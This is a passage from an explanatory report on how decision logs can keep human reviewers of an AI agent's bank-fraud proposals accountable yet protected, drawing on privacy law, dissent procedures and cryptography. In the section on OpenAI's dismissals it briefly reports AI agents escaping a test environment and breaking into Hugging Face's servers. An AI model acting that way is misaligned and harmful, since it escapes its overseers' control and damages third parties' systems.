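Pritchard's entry would then need only one extra field, "Quota version 3". An investigator who opened it would find who had decided how much time she got, and a blank where they should have recorded a test. Naming these managers is easier to justify than naming people in Pritchard's own entry, because the managers made one decision, had time to think about it and could have refused.

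## Who outside the organisation may learn a reviewer's name?

When the grieving customer complains, she may ask the bank who froze her account. The bank can restrict which employees see Pritchard's name, but it can't stop a customer who learns it from posting it online that evening. Social media moderators, who also make quick decisions about strangers' accounts, have already experienced what can happen when their names get out, because some of those strangers are dangerous.

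### What exposure can do

In October 2016 Facebook added an activity log to its Groups so that a group's administrators could see one another's actions. The Register's *Oops! Facebook outed its antiterror cops whilst they banned admins* (2017) explains how the log exposed the company's workers. Whenever somebody became an administrator, the software posted a notice in the log. If a Facebook moderator later banned that administrator, for example for posting a beheading video, the log wasn't supposed to show it. But because of a bug, the software recorded the removal of the original notice, along with information about the moderator. The group's remaining administrators could then find out who had banned their colleague.

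The bug affected about 1,000 employees and contractors, around 40 of whom worked on counter-terrorism in Dublin. Facebook discovered it in early November and fixed it two weeks later. The Guardian reported that Facebook had given six workers special attention because people with possible links to terrorism might have seen their details. One of the six, an Iraqi-born Irish citizen, fled Dublin after learning that seven people he had banned, all associated with a terrorist group, had viewed his profile.

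Facebook replied that people had probably viewed only a small fraction of the names, and that it never had evidence of a threat to the workers or their families. It also found no profile views by suspected members of Islamic State, according to the Associated Press. The man who fled may never have been in danger, but he had to decide what to do before anyone could tell him that.

Facebook's fix was to create work accounts with no link to moderators' personal ones. If moderators had already been using such accounts, the same bug would have revealed much less about them.

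After Elon Musk bought Twitter in 2022, he deliberately exposed internal records, known as the Twitter Files, by giving them to journalists. He wanted to show how the company's former managers had made decisions such as blocking a newspaper story about Hunter Biden's laptop. Yoel Roth, the former head of trust and safety (the tech industry's term for work against abuse, fraud and illegal content), had played a key role in that decision and in suspending Donald Trump's account. O'Sullivan reported in *Former top Twitter official forced to leave home due to threats* that threats drove Roth from his home within days of the release.

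The records weren't the only cause. Roth told Congress that the threats followed Musk's false allegation that Roth condoned paedophilia, and that he had to sell his home after the *Daily Mail* published where he lived (Bove, 2023, *Twitter’s ex-safety chief says he got a ‘wave of homophobic and antisemitic threats’*). Roth was also a senior executive whose decisions affected political debate across the country, so the public had good reason to want to know how he made them. Former executives admitted to Congress that blocking the laptop story had been a mistake.

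What happened to employees much more junior than Roth is harder to justify. He testified that strangers published the personal details of these employees, some as far away as Manila, and threatened their families. He thought they had suffered at least as much as he had. They had probably never expected a new owner to publish the company's records. Pritchard's managers might sincerely promise to keep the log private, but a new owner might not keep that promise.

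Governments can also act against people because of this kind of work. In May 2025 the US Secretary of State, Marco Rubio, announced visa restrictions on foreigners he considered complicit in censoring Americans. In December the State Department sent consular staff a memo about applicants for H-1B visas, which technology companies often use to hire skilled foreigners. It told staff to search CVs, LinkedIn profiles and press coverage for work such as fact-checking, content moderation, compliance, and trust and safety, according to Michigan Public's *State Department to deny visas to fact checkers and others, citing 'censorship'* (2025). The memo mentioned financial services companies as well as social media. A spokesperson said the administration was defending Americans' freedom of expression against foreigners who wished to censor them.

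Later that month Rubio barred five people from the country, including a former European commissioner and the heads of organisations that study or campaign against online abuse and disinformation. None was a front-line moderator, but Rubio warned others to "reverse course".

*Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Marco Rubio* (2026), from the US District Court for the District of Columbia, reports that many members of the coalition, a group of technology researchers, stopped signing in at its events after the December measures and no longer documented their work as a group. Some declined to put their names on its annual report, and others asked to be removed from its website. These accounts came mainly from the coalition, which had to show harm in order to sue, and the government dismissed them as anxiety. But the judge, James Boasberg, found the fear well founded because two of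 the five people Rubio had barred led organisations that belonged to the coalition.

Boasberg suspended the policy in July 2026 because he thought it probably violated the First Amendment. He wrote that foreigners could reasonably believe the policy put their immigration status at risk "simply because they work in content moderation", Raymond reported for Reuters. The case continues, and the court clarified the suspension in November at the coalition's request, according to the docket on the Knight First Amendment Institute's page *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Rubio*.

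Consular staff were looking at CVs and LinkedIn, so removing names from a log wouldn't have hidden anyone's occupation. But a leaked log with names would reveal more than a CV does, because it would list the posts or accounts each person had acted against.

Pritchard is much less prominent than Roth, and few people have political reasons to hate a fraud analyst. But some of the accounts she freezes belong to criminals. If she approves all 300 of the agent's proposals in a shift and six are wrong, the other 294 freezes are correct. If the bank printed her name on every letter, it would give her name to 49 people whose accounts she had rightly frozen for every customer she had wronged.

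### Why an affected person may want the name

The customer can't contest a decision properly if the bank controls all the evidence about it. Suppose she suspects that her ex-husband's new partner, who works at the bank, was involved in the freeze. If the partner was the analyst, the customer would recognise the name at once, but the bank could look at the same name and see no conflict of interest.

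Bias is harder for her to prove, even if she knows the analyst's name. If an analyst freezes the accounts of customers with foreign surnames more readily than others, one customer's case won't reveal it. Detecting the bias requires comparing that analyst's decisions across many customers, which only the bank or an authority with access to its log can do. The name might help customers with similar complaints find one another, but so would a code for the analyst on their letters.

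The customer may also suspect that no human looked at her case. A name is weak evidence that someone did, as the dispute over Cigna's bulk denials showed. The time the analyst spent and the number of cases in the queue would be better evidence.

### The Pankki S case

In *Pankki S* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, considered a request for employees' names. J.M., who made the request, had been both an employee and a customer of a Finnish bank. In 2014 he learned that colleagues had looked at his customer data several times in late 2013. The bank later dismissed him. In May 2018, four days after the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) began to apply, he asked who had looked, when and why.

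The bank refused to identify the employees but explained why they had looked at J.M.'s data. J.M. had advised a customer whose debtor shared his surname. The bank's internal auditors wanted to know whether J.M. was that debtor, which could have meant a conflict of interest, and they concluded that he had none. Everyone who had looked at his data had given the auditors a statement of their reasons.

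J.M. doubted this explanation. According to the law firm Bird & Bird, he argued that people can't effectively check whether access to their data was lawful if they can't learn who accessed it. Finland's data protection authority rejected his request on the grounds that the log contained the employees' personal data, not his.

The court's reasoning, in paragraphs 75 to 83 of the judgment, runs as follows:

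1. Information about who looked at J.M.'s data could count as his personal data. It could help him check that employees had really acted on the bank's instructions.
2. The same information is also the employees' personal data, because it identifies them.
3. A person's right to see their data should not adversely affect the rights of others. Giving J.M. the names might be necessary for him to check that the bank had acted lawfully, but it could also infringe the employees' rights.
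4. Those rights therefore have to be balanced. Where possible, the bank should choose a way to inform J.M. that doesn't infringe the employees' rights, but it can't use their rights as a reason to tell him nothing.
5. J.M. wasn't claiming that the employees had acted without instructions. He doubted the purpose that the bank had given him.
6. If he found the bank's answer insufficient, he could complain to the data protection authority, which can demand any information it needs from the bank.
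7. He was therefore entitled to know when and why employees had looked at his data. He could learn who they were only if this was essential for exercising his rights under the GDPR, and only if the employees' rights were taken into account.

The fifth step is less convincing than the rest. If J.M. had learned that the employees worked in his local branch instead of the audit department, he would have had good reason to doubt the bank's explanation. So names could help a customer test the stated purpose. But J.M. could have learned the same thing from the employees' jobs, so the bank could have answered this doubt without naming anyone.

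The test also requires the customer to show that she needs a name before she knows whether it will mean anything to her. The data protection authority can solve this problem by looking at the name on her behalf, but the process is slow. Finland's authority rejected J.M.'s application more than two years after he first asked the bank, and the EU court's ruling came almost three years after that.

The court limited this protection to employees who act under the employer's authority and follow its instructions. It did not decide what a customer may learn about someone who misuses the system for private reasons. An analyst who looked up his ex-wife's account out of jealousy would have a much weaker claim to stay unnamed than one who opened an account as part of his assigned work.

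### A more generous rule in Denmark

Denmark's data protection authority used to treat logs as a security measure that people had no right to see. Clemens Advokatfirma's *Insight Into Personal Data Processing Includes Log Files* (2025) reports that the authority changed its practice after the EU ruling and now has a rule of thumb for names. If the person asking gives a specific purpose for learning an employee's identity, the organisation must disclose the name. If the person only wants to see the log in general, the employee's interests may justify leaving the name out.

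Giving a specific purpose is easier than showing that the name is essential. J.M. might well have met this requirement, since he had a particular suspicion about why his colleagues had looked at his data. But the organisation still has to assess each case in writing, and it can't disclose the name if doing so would violate the employee's rights. An employee could presumably object to being named to a violent customer, even if the customer had given a plausible purpose.

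Denmark made it an offence to disclose pilots' incident reports, but it lets outsiders learn some employees' names fairly easily. The two policies are compatible because a pilot's report describes the pilot's own mistake, while a customer who asks for an employee's name wants to know who looked at her private information.

### What could the bank's customer find out?

*Pankki S* is about employees who look at data. The ruling probably covers Pritchard if the customer is in France, because she had to look at the customer's payments to review the freeze. British courts don't have to follow the ruling, because it came after Britain left the EU, but they may take it into account.

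The bank would have to tell the customer when somebody looked at her data and that they were checking for fraud. National law can restrict the right to this information, and a bank might be able to delay its answer while it investigates a suspected criminal. The court found no sign that such a restriction applied in J.M.'s case, and held that the fact that the organisation was a bank made no difference in itself.

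Whether she needs Pritchard's name depends on what she is trying to find out.

| What the customer suspects | What could settle it | Does she need a name? |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody read her case | How long the analyst had it open, and how many others the analyst handled that day | No |
| The bank ignored her warning to the branch | What the analyst's screen showed | No |
| The same analyst keeps freezing her account | Whether the entries carry the same code | No |
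| Her ex-husband's new partner was involved | A search of the log for that person | Only the one she already has |
| The analyst treats some ethnic groups more harshly | A comparison of the analyst's decisions | No, but an authority may need the whole log |

In the fourth case, she can give the bank the name she suspects and ask whether that person handled her account. This protects Pritchard, because the bank can answer no without saying who did. A customer could abuse this by asking about every employee she can find on LinkedIn, so the bank should ask for a reason and limit the number of names. If she doesn't trust the bank to answer honestly, she can ask the authority to check.

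Pritchard's customer would learn most from the second row. The analyst's screen left out the branch's note, so the customer could show that the bank had the information it needed and failed to use it. Pritchard's name wouldn't strengthen that complaint and might weaken it, because the bank could apologise for one employee's mistake and leave the screen as it was.

The customer may sometimes need a name for reasons outside data protection law. If her ex-husband had used the bank's system to track her spending, she might want a court to order him to stay away. The test in *Pankki S* covers only rights under the GDPR, such as correcting her data or claiming compensation, so she would probably have to get proof of his identity through the police or the courts.

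### Officials, police, judges and doctors

People who work for public institutions usually have a weaker claim to anonymity than a bank's employees, because those institutions act on behalf of the public.

British public bodies often use seniority to decide whether to disclose an official's name. Under the Information Commissioner's Office's guidance on freedom of information requests, it is generally fairer to name senior officials than junior ones, because senior officials are responsible for major decisions. Junior employees who represent the organisation in public may also have to expect disclosure. The distinction is not firm in court, however. In 2024 the Court of Appeal refused to let ministers routinely redact junior civil servants' names in documents disclosed for judicial review.

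If the bank followed the guidance, it would give the customer the head of fraud's name but not Pritchard's. The head of fraud chose the score that triggers a freeze and can change it, so the customer would also have the name of someone who can fix the problem.

Police officers are often junior, but they can injure people, so the public needs some way to identify them. In the European Court of Human Rights case *Hentschel and Stark v. Germany* (2017), two supporters claimed that riot police had attacked them as they left a football match in Munich in December 2007. Ingo Hentschel said an officer hit him on the head with a truncheon, and Matthias Stark said an officer pepper-sprayed him in the face at close range. The officers wore helmets and identical uniforms without name tags. The only number on each helmet identified a squad of eight to ten people.

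The prosecutor initially found evidence that some officers had used truncheons disproportionately, including against women and children, but couldn't link any act to a particular officer. He closed the investigation, reopened it after an appeal and then closed it again. When the two men asked a German court to force a prosecution, it refused because they hadn't identified a suspect, though they needed an investigation to do that.

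The European court couldn't establish beyond reasonable doubt that police had caused the injuries, so it found no violation over the treatment itself. But it found that Germany had failed to investigate properly, as the Bavarian legal publication BayRVR (2017) reported. Investigators had interviewed about 40 witnesses but not the ordinary members of the squads. They had received only excerpts from the police's own videos, and the police had since deleted the originals.

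The missing numbers made the other steps in the investigation more important, though the court did not hold that the missing numbers alone had ruined it. This is because investigators who can't identify one officer have to question the whole squad. With a role-only record, the bank would likewise have to question all twelve analysts on shift, who might not remember the case after a few months.

The court recommended that masked officers visibly display a distinctive sign, such as a warrant number, which is more specific than a squad number but doesn't reveal a name. This protects their anonymity while letting investigators identify and question them. Similarly, a customer could complain about a particular decision if the bank's letter carried a reference number that its investigators could trace to the reviewer. The letters about Pritchard's decisions wouldn't all need to carry the same number.

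Judges in Britain have almost no right to anonymity. In 2023 ten-year-old Sara Sharif was murdered by her father and stepmother in England, and journalists wanted to report on the family court judges who had dealt with her case years earlier. A High Court judge banned them from publishing the judges' names. Two journalists got the order overturned in the Court of Appeal's *Louise Tickle and Hannah Summers v. The BBC* (2025). The court found that the judge had no power to make the order and that there was no evidence of physical threats to the judges he had tried to protect, Local Government Lawyer reported. It accepted that a judge could in theory be anonymous but thought this highly unlikely, according to the Financial Remedies Journal's *Louise Tickle & Anor v The BBC & Ors*.

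According to the journal, the integrity of the justice system depends on judges being named, even when they hear a case in private. But a judge can ask for more evidence and give detailed reasons, while Pritchard has 96 seconds, which is too little time to do either. If the bank used this ruling to justify naming her, it would make her as publicly identifiable as a judge without giving her the same powers.

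Hospital staff have a stronger claim to protection, but not a permanent one. In *Abbasi v Newcastle upon Tyne Hospitals* (2025), the UK Supreme Court considered the cases of two children who had died after disputes about ending their life-sustaining treatment. Courts had indefinitely banned anyone from identifying the clinicians involved. The parents wanted to speak publicly about their children's care, and the Supreme Court let them. It accepted that clinicians may need protection during such a dispute and for a time afterwards, but said those who need it for longer should normally make their own case to the court.

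Both British rulings suggest that a general fear of abuse isn't enough to hide names indefinitely. But they were about court orders that stopped people from publishing names they might already know. The parents had met their children's doctors, whereas Pritchard's customer has never met her and would learn her name only if the bank disclosed it.

Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about posts on Facebook and Instagram, keeps individual names out of its rulings. It publishes a list of all its members but doesn't reveal which five sat on the panel that prepared a decision. A majority of the whole board must approve the decision, and any disagreement appears in the text without the dissenters' names. This makes it hard for someone angry about a ruling to target the members who prepared it.

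This protects members who handle posts about wars or extremist groups. But outsiders can't tell whether somebody with a conflict of interest took part, so they have to trust the board to exclude that person. The board partly makes up for this by publishing long explanations that readers can challenge on their merits. The bank's customer would learn much less from a letter saying that "our fraud team" had frozen her account. If the bank wants to keep Pritchard's name from her, it should at least tell her what the analyst saw and why it looked like fraud.

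## How do records help or expose people who object?

Pritchard might want her name in the log if she disagreed with her instructions. Suppose she had written in the log, a month before the funeral freeze, that she couldn't judge family transfers without the branch's notes, and the operations manager had replied that she should carry on. The names and dates would show that she had warned the bank and who had overruled her. But many systems also record who opens each entry. If a journalist obtained a copy of her objection, the bank could use those access records to look for the source.

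### An objection on the record

On 28 January 1986, a seal in one of the space shuttle Challenger's booster rockets failed in the cold, and the shuttle broke apart soon after launch, killing all seven people on board. Six months earlier, Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at the company that made the boosters, had warned a vice-president in a memo that a seal failure could cause "a catastrophe of the highest order". The night before the launch, engineers at the company argued for a delay, but their managers overruled them. Allan McDonald, the company's senior representative at the launch site, refused to sign the recommendation to launch, so a manager above him signed it.

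These documents helped a presidential commission establish who had objected and who had gone ahead. They didn't save the crew, partly because the NASA officials who made the final decision never learned of the engineers' opposition. A warning Pritchard types into one of her 300 daily entries could easily go unread too.

Her objection could also count against her. If she writes that she can't judge these cases and then approves the next one, a customer's lawyer can argue that she knew the approval was unsafe. The record protects her much better if it also shows how the manager replied and whether she was free to refuse.

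### How the US nuclear regulator handles dissent

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates civilian nuclear power in the United States, has a formal procedure that obliges somebody to answer. An employee who helps write or review a draft can file a "non-concurrence", which the NRC describes as a formal way of communicating disagreement with the document. Once the agency has settled its position, an employee or contractor can file a "differing professional opinion" instead. A 2023 directive from the NRC (2023) sets out the steps:

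1. The objector fills in a form explaining the agency's position, what is wrong with it, what could happen if the agency keeps it, and what the alternatives are. The form also asks whom the objector has already talked to about the problem.
2. A programme manager decides whether the objection qualifies, and may first try to settle it informally.
3. A panel, normally of three people, investigates. The objector can suggest members, and nobody on the panel should have authority over the objector.
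4. The panel agrees a summary of the issues with the objector and writes a report. It should ignore the objector's qualifications and possible motives.
5. A senior manager, normally the head of the office that produced the disputed document, makes the decision and sends the objector the reasons. The panel's advice isn't binding.
6. An employee who disagrees can appeal to the agency's top manager or, for some offices, to the commissioners. Contractors can't appeal.

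The fifth step is a weakness, because the person deciding may already have approved the position in dispute. But that person has to explain in writing why the objector is wrong, and the agency keeps the file for 30 years. Objectors can work on their case during paid hours. They have to carry out the final decision even if they disagree with it.

Under the directive, objectors should refer to other people by title or organisation, which keeps the argument on the technical problem. Objectors normally give their own names, but they can hand an unsigned objection to a manager who agrees to file it and pass messages back and forth. The NRC doesn't accept objections from people whom nobody can identify. When the case closes, objectors can ask the NRC to publish the file and remove their names. The NRC warns that it can't always protect an identity, partly because anyone can request its records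 under freedom of information law.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) used to aim to decide on staff objections within 135 working days, but didn't always do so. In March 2026 it cut the target to between 11 and 21 working days, according to Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026). Mike King, the NRC's executive director for operations, said that many of the objections were "not all that safety significant". Staff use the program's two procedures for objecting about ten times a year at most. Those who handle a case will now work on nothing else until they finish.

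The agency took an average of 7.5 working days in two trials of the faster process. Both trials involved non-concurrences, so they can't show whether a panel could properly investigate a complicated reactor problem in four weeks. The old schedule gave the panel 75 working days for its report alone.

At the bank, a procedure like this would suit Pritchard's complaint about the missing notes, which affect thousands of decisions, but it would be far too slow for her doubts about a single freeze.

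### What happened to people who filed

In a survey of employees who had filed non-concurrences, 75% said they had received poor performance reviews afterwards, according to Government Executive's *Staffers at Nuclear Regulatory Commission Report Backlash After Dissent* (2014). A quarter said supervisors or colleagues had verbally abused them, and only 32% thought the agency had fully considered their views. An NRC spokesman pointed out that the head of the risk analysis division had filed an objection and kept his job. But he was a senior manager, so his experience is weak evidence of what would happen to a junior engineer.

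The survey recorded what objectors believed, and some may have received poor reviews for other reasons. The NRC's *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2018), which includes the agency's own study of reprisals, reports that its inspector general looked into this in 2010 and confirmed several cases in which an objector's rating fell in the next review period. But the inspector general couldn't establish that the objection had caused the fall.

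The study also covers surveys of the whole NRC staff. In 2015, 77% thought it was safe to speak up, compared with 45% in 1998. But about a third believed that using the formal procedures harmed people's careers, and around half didn't know whether it did. About 15% would not use the procedures, and most of them gave fear of the consequences as the reason. Yet the study found only about five reports of reprisal in three years. It suggests that people may not report reprisals because they expect disbelief, inaction or further punishment.

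So few people file objections that it was hard to keep them anonymous in the statistics. Before releasing the study, the NRC blacked out the objectors' survey answers and response rates. Somebody then leaked an uncensored page to Dave Lochbaum of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group. In *NRC’s Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment*, Lochbaum (2018) worked out from the percentages that nine people who had filed differing professional opinions had probably answered the 2013 survey. In the 2016 survey, 100% of such respondents reported a negative consequence, though he conceded that this could be one person.

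Lochbaum argued that the agency had no good reason to censor the page because it identified nobody. Strangers probably couldn't have identified anyone from it, but colleagues might know who had filed that year. If only one person answered, those colleagues could infer from "100%" exactly what that person had said. A bank would have the same problem if it published survey results for the two or three analysts who had objected.

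The NRC isn't unusual in this respect. In *Stifling Dissent*, the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, reviewed dissent procedures at six federal agencies. It found that many employees feared retaliation and considered the procedures a waste of time, although some who had used them said nobody had retaliated. It also found few public examples of an objection changing a policy.

### The Tumbler Ridge dispute

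A dispute at OpenAI over whether to call the police shows why it matters who recorded what. On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed her mother and stepbrother, then five children and an educational assistant at her former school. OpenAI had flagged her ChatGPT conversations about gun violence in June 2025 but did not alert the police.

British Columbia sued OpenAI in September 2026 for failing to contact the police, Moon (2026) reports in *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*. The province alleges that members of the safety team recommended contacting them, and that chief executive Sam Altman and other leaders overruled the team members. It cites whistleblowers who spoke to *The Wall Street Journal*, according to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026), which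 draws on a report in *The Guardian*.

Other lawsuits give a different account of who decided, alleging that OpenAI's global affairs team, led by the political strategist Chris Lehane, blocked the recommendations (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*). OpenAI denies these claims. After the attack, the company said it had banned the account in 2025 but had judged that the conversations didn't show a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm, its threshold for telling the police.

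Both accounts in the lawsuits could be true, for example if Lehane's team advised against a call and Altman agreed. But they would lead an investigator to different people. A dated entry with the staff's recommendation, the decision, the reason for it and the name of the person who made it would largely settle the question. If OpenAI's employees wrote any of this down at the time, the lawsuits may reveal it, because American courts can order companies to hand over relevant documents.

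Such a record could also help the person who refused. Reporting a user to the police is a serious step, and most people who write about violence never attack anyone. A reason written in June 2025 would show what the decision-maker knew before hindsight made the danger look obvious. But if OpenAI had recorded only that "the safety team" recommended a call, nobody could tell which employees had argued for it and which had disagreed.

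### How access records can identify a source

Records of who opened or exported log entries deter idle searches for a reviewer's name, but they can also help an organisation find an employee who went to the press.

Suppose a newspaper quotes three of the bank's log entries. A thousand employees can open the log, and each entry was opened by 40 of them. If opening one entry had nothing to do with opening another, the expected number of people who opened all three would be 1,000 × 0.04³, or 0.064. An investigator who found one name on all three lists might therefore conclude that this person leaked the entries.

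But people don't open entries at random. An engineer studying bad freezes would have read all three entries as part of her job. The real source might have photographed a colleague's screen and so appear on none of the lists.

The US National Security Agency narrowed down the suspects in a leak in a similar way in 2017, after a news site obtained a secret report on Russian interference in American elections. According to the FBI's affidavit, six people had printed the report. The agency checked their work computers and found that one of them, a contractor named Reality Winner, had been in email contact with the site. She pleaded guilty and went to prison. The printing records alone would have left five other people under suspicion.

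Access records can also protect someone who objects openly. According to the NRC's study, an employee making an initial case of discrimination must show, among other things, that the people responsible knew about the objection. A manager who demotes Pritchard can claim never to have seen her objection, but that defence fails if the access records show that the manager opened it a week before the demotion.

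### The dismissals at OpenAI

In October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, Associated Press).

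The researchers dispute this. Korbak said the company told him the reason was how he had communicated with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. OpenAI had brought in METR to investigate an incident in which OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of another company, Hugging Face. He said that talking to METR was his job and that he received no further explanation.

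Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable. In their letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the researchers said he had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. Balesni believes the company fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. The researchers also warned that OpenAI's communication about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement over safety.

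Outsiders can't yet tell which account is right. OpenAI hasn't specified what the researchers shared, and they may have broken a rule that the company then enforced more harshly because of their views. A record of what METR was entitled to see, and who had approved each disclosure, would help show whether they broke a rule. Comparing the case with how OpenAI treated other employees who mishandled information would help show whether their views affected the enforcement.

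OpenAI's earlier statement referred to its policies on "accessing and handling" sensitive information, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026). The word "accessing" may mean investigators checked who had opened particular files, but the statement doesn't explain how they identified the three researchers. *The Wall Street Journal* first reported the dismissals without naming the researchers and later added their names, citing anonymous sources. The researchers then gave their own account publicly.

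### What whistleblower law covers

Aviation's immunity rules mostly protect people who report their own mistakes. Whistleblower laws protect people who report that their organisation is breaking the law or putting others in danger, but usually only if they tell particular people. Someone who objects only in the log may therefore have no protection.

EU Directive 2019/1937 protects workers who report breaches of certain EU laws, including those on data protection and financial services. Organisations with at least 50 workers must generally have an internal channel for reports. Without the reporter's explicit consent, staff who run the channel may not reveal the reporter's identity, or information that would let others work it out, to anyone else unless the law requires disclosure for an official investigation or court case. If the reporter then suffers a penalty at work, the employer must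 prove that it had another justification.

Article 87 of the AI Act extends these protections to people who report breaches of the Act, and has applied since August 2026. The Act's main duties for high-risk systems don't start until December 2027, so there are still few breaches of those duties to report.

The directive almost certainly doesn't cover a reviewer who objects in a log entry and tells nobody else. To qualify, she has to use the internal channel, go to an authority or, in limited circumstances, speak publicly. She also needs reasonable grounds to believe that she is reporting a breach, and a log entry such as "can't judge this without the branch's notes" may not describe a breach.

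If Pritchard worked in France, she could send the same complaint through the channel and explain which law she thought the bank was breaking. But if her objection were already in the log under her name, colleagues who had read it and heard about the report could guess who had made it, despite the duty of confidentiality.

**California's SB 53**, in force since January 2026, protects employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents at companies that develop the most powerful AI models. They can report violations of the law, or a specific and substantial danger arising from a "catastrophic risk". The largest developers must also let them report anonymously inside the company and give them monthly updates on the investigation.

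Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk has to involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. So the law probably wouldn't have protected the employees who wanted to alert the police before Tumbler Ridge, even if it had been in force in 2025. It covers reports to California's attorney general, federal authorities, the employee's managers and certain colleagues who can investigate or fix the problem. It doesn't list outside evaluators such as METR, so it would be little help to Korbak if he relied only on what he had told METR.

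SB 53 could cover a log entry if the reviewer's manager reads it and it describes the kind of danger the law covers. A court would have to decide whether writing about the danger in a routine record counts as disclosing it to the manager. An entry that no manager opens is much less likely to qualify. SB 53 doesn't protect Pritchard in any case, because her bank doesn't develop frontier AI models.

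The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill, would cover far more employers. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 with support from both parties, but it has not become law. If it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

The bill would protect people who report violations of federal law involving AI, or a failure to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger that AI poses to public safety. It has no 50-casualty threshold, so it might have covered the OpenAI employees if they reasonably believed that the company was ignoring such a danger. Like SB 53, it would protect reports to a supervisor but doesn't clearly protect an entry in a log that the supervisor may never read. A reviewer who wanted protection under the bill or SB 53 would be safer sending the objection directly to her manager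 and keeping proof that she sent it.

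## How can a log keep a reviewer's identity sealed, and when should it be opened?

The bank can split the identity in Pritchard's log entry into parts and let different people see different parts. Ordinary software can do most of this. It is harder to stop colleagues from working out her name from the parts they can see, and to agree on when somebody may look it up.

### From a staff number to a code

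Her role, "fraud analyst", can stay in the entry for everyone to read. The bank also needs a stable code for each analyst so it can compare their override rates.

One shortcut is to put each analyst's staff number through a hash function, a procedure that scrambles any input into a string of characters. The same number always gives the same string, and nobody can feasibly run the procedure backwards.

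If the fraud department has 200 employees, a nosy colleague can find Pritchard's staff number without reversing the hash. The colleague can hash all 200 staff numbers and see which result matches the string in Pritchard's entry, which would take a laptop a fraction of a second. Without a staff list, the colleague could try every five-digit number, which takes only 100,000 attempts.

The FTC, the US consumer regulator, published *No, hashing still doesn't make your data anonymous* in 2024. Spain's data protection authority warns that hashed data become easier to identify if people know what kind of data was hashed, such as phone numbers from a particular Spanish operator, according to Inside Privacy's *Spanish Supervisory Authority and EDPS release guidance on hashing for data pseudonymization*.

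A keyed hash solves this problem. The bank mixes a long secret number, the key, into each staff number before scrambling it. A colleague who tries all 200 staff numbers without the key will find no match, and a typical key has about 10⁷⁷ possible values, far too many to guess. But anyone who has the key can find Pritchard within 200 attempts, so the bank has to guard the key as carefully as a list of names.

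The alternative is to choose codes at random, as the bank did with R-0417. Zimmer, Burkert and colleagues (2019) point out in *PEEPLL*, a design for coding identities in security logs, that nobody can work out whose code it is by trying every input if the code is random. A minor drawback for a single log is that every system recording Pritchard's decisions has to look up her code in the same table.

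The bank then encrypts the names in the table, which turns them into sealed identities.

| Part | Content (invented) | Where it is | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role | Fraud analyst | Log | Everyone with access to the log |
| Code | R-0417 | Log | Supervisors, safety team, investigators |
| Name | Encrypted | Separate table | Nobody, until custodians open it |

### Splitting the key

If the head of fraud holds the key to the encrypted names, the seal won't protect Pritchard from the person most likely to punish her. The bank can instead split the key among three custodians, so that it takes two of them to open a name.

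The cryptographer Adi Shamir published a way to do this in 1979. His method relies on the fact that two points determine a straight line. Suppose the key is 17. The bank picks a secret slope, say 5, so the line is y = 17 + 5x. The bank gives the first custodian the line's height at x = 1, which is 22, the second its height at x = 2, which is 27, and the third its height at x = 3, which is 32.

If the first and third custodians cooperate, they can see that the line rises by 10 over two steps, so its slope is 5. One step back from 22 brings them to 17. A custodian working alone has a single point, and lines from many different keys pass through it. (Real systems use enormous numbers and arithmetic that wraps around like a clock, so a single share reveals nothing about the key.)

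But once two custodians have rebuilt the key, either could copy it and open every other name later. Petersen (2018) built a prototype for log data that avoids this by combining Shamir's method with ElGamal encryption. Each custodian uses their own share to do part of the decryption, and the combined parts reveal one name without anyone rebuilding the full key.

Requiring two of the three custodians is a compromise. The bank can still open a name if one custodian is ill or has lost their share. One corrupt custodian can't open a name alone, but two working together can open all of them.

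### Group signatures and automatic thresholds

The bank also has to trust whoever maintains the table. An administrator with a grudge could swap two rows and make Pritchard answer for somebody else's decisions.

David Chaum and Eugène van Heyst introduced a possible solution, group signatures, in 1991. Each analyst would sign decisions with her own secret digital key. Anyone could check that a member of the group had signed, but not which member. If necessary, the signature could be opened to reveal who signed. In later versions, even the manager who opens signatures can't falsely attribute one to a member.

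Those later versions also make it hard to tell whether two signatures came from the same person. This protects privacy, but it would hide an analyst who almost never overrides the agent, so the bank would still have to add a code to each entry.

Biskup and Flegel, in *On Pseudonymization of Audit Data for Intrusion Detection*, wanted to avoid relying on anyone's promise not to look. Their method builds the codes in a security log out of shares like the custodians' numbers. Suspicious events add shares to the log, and whoever monitors the log can reconstruct the identity only once there are enough shares.

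Suppose the bank attached a share to every approval that took less than five seconds, and set the threshold at 50 shares. Pritchard's colleague who approves 40 freezes a day after four seconds each would lose his anonymity on the second day. Pritchard would stay anonymous because she took 96 seconds.

A careless analyst who opens each case, looks at his phone for a minute and then approves it might not cross the speed threshold. An experienced analyst who recognises blatant fraud at a glance could cross it without doing anything wrong. Because speed is only a rough sign of carelessness, the bank would do better to have the threshold alert the custodians than reveal a name.

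### Detecting changes to the log

None of this protects the rest of the entry. After the complaint about the funeral, a manager might edit entry 212 to claim that Pritchard's screen had shown the branch's note.

A hash chain would expose the change. The software hashes each entry and stores the result in the next one. If the manager edits anything in entry 212, its hash no longer matches the one stored in entry 213.

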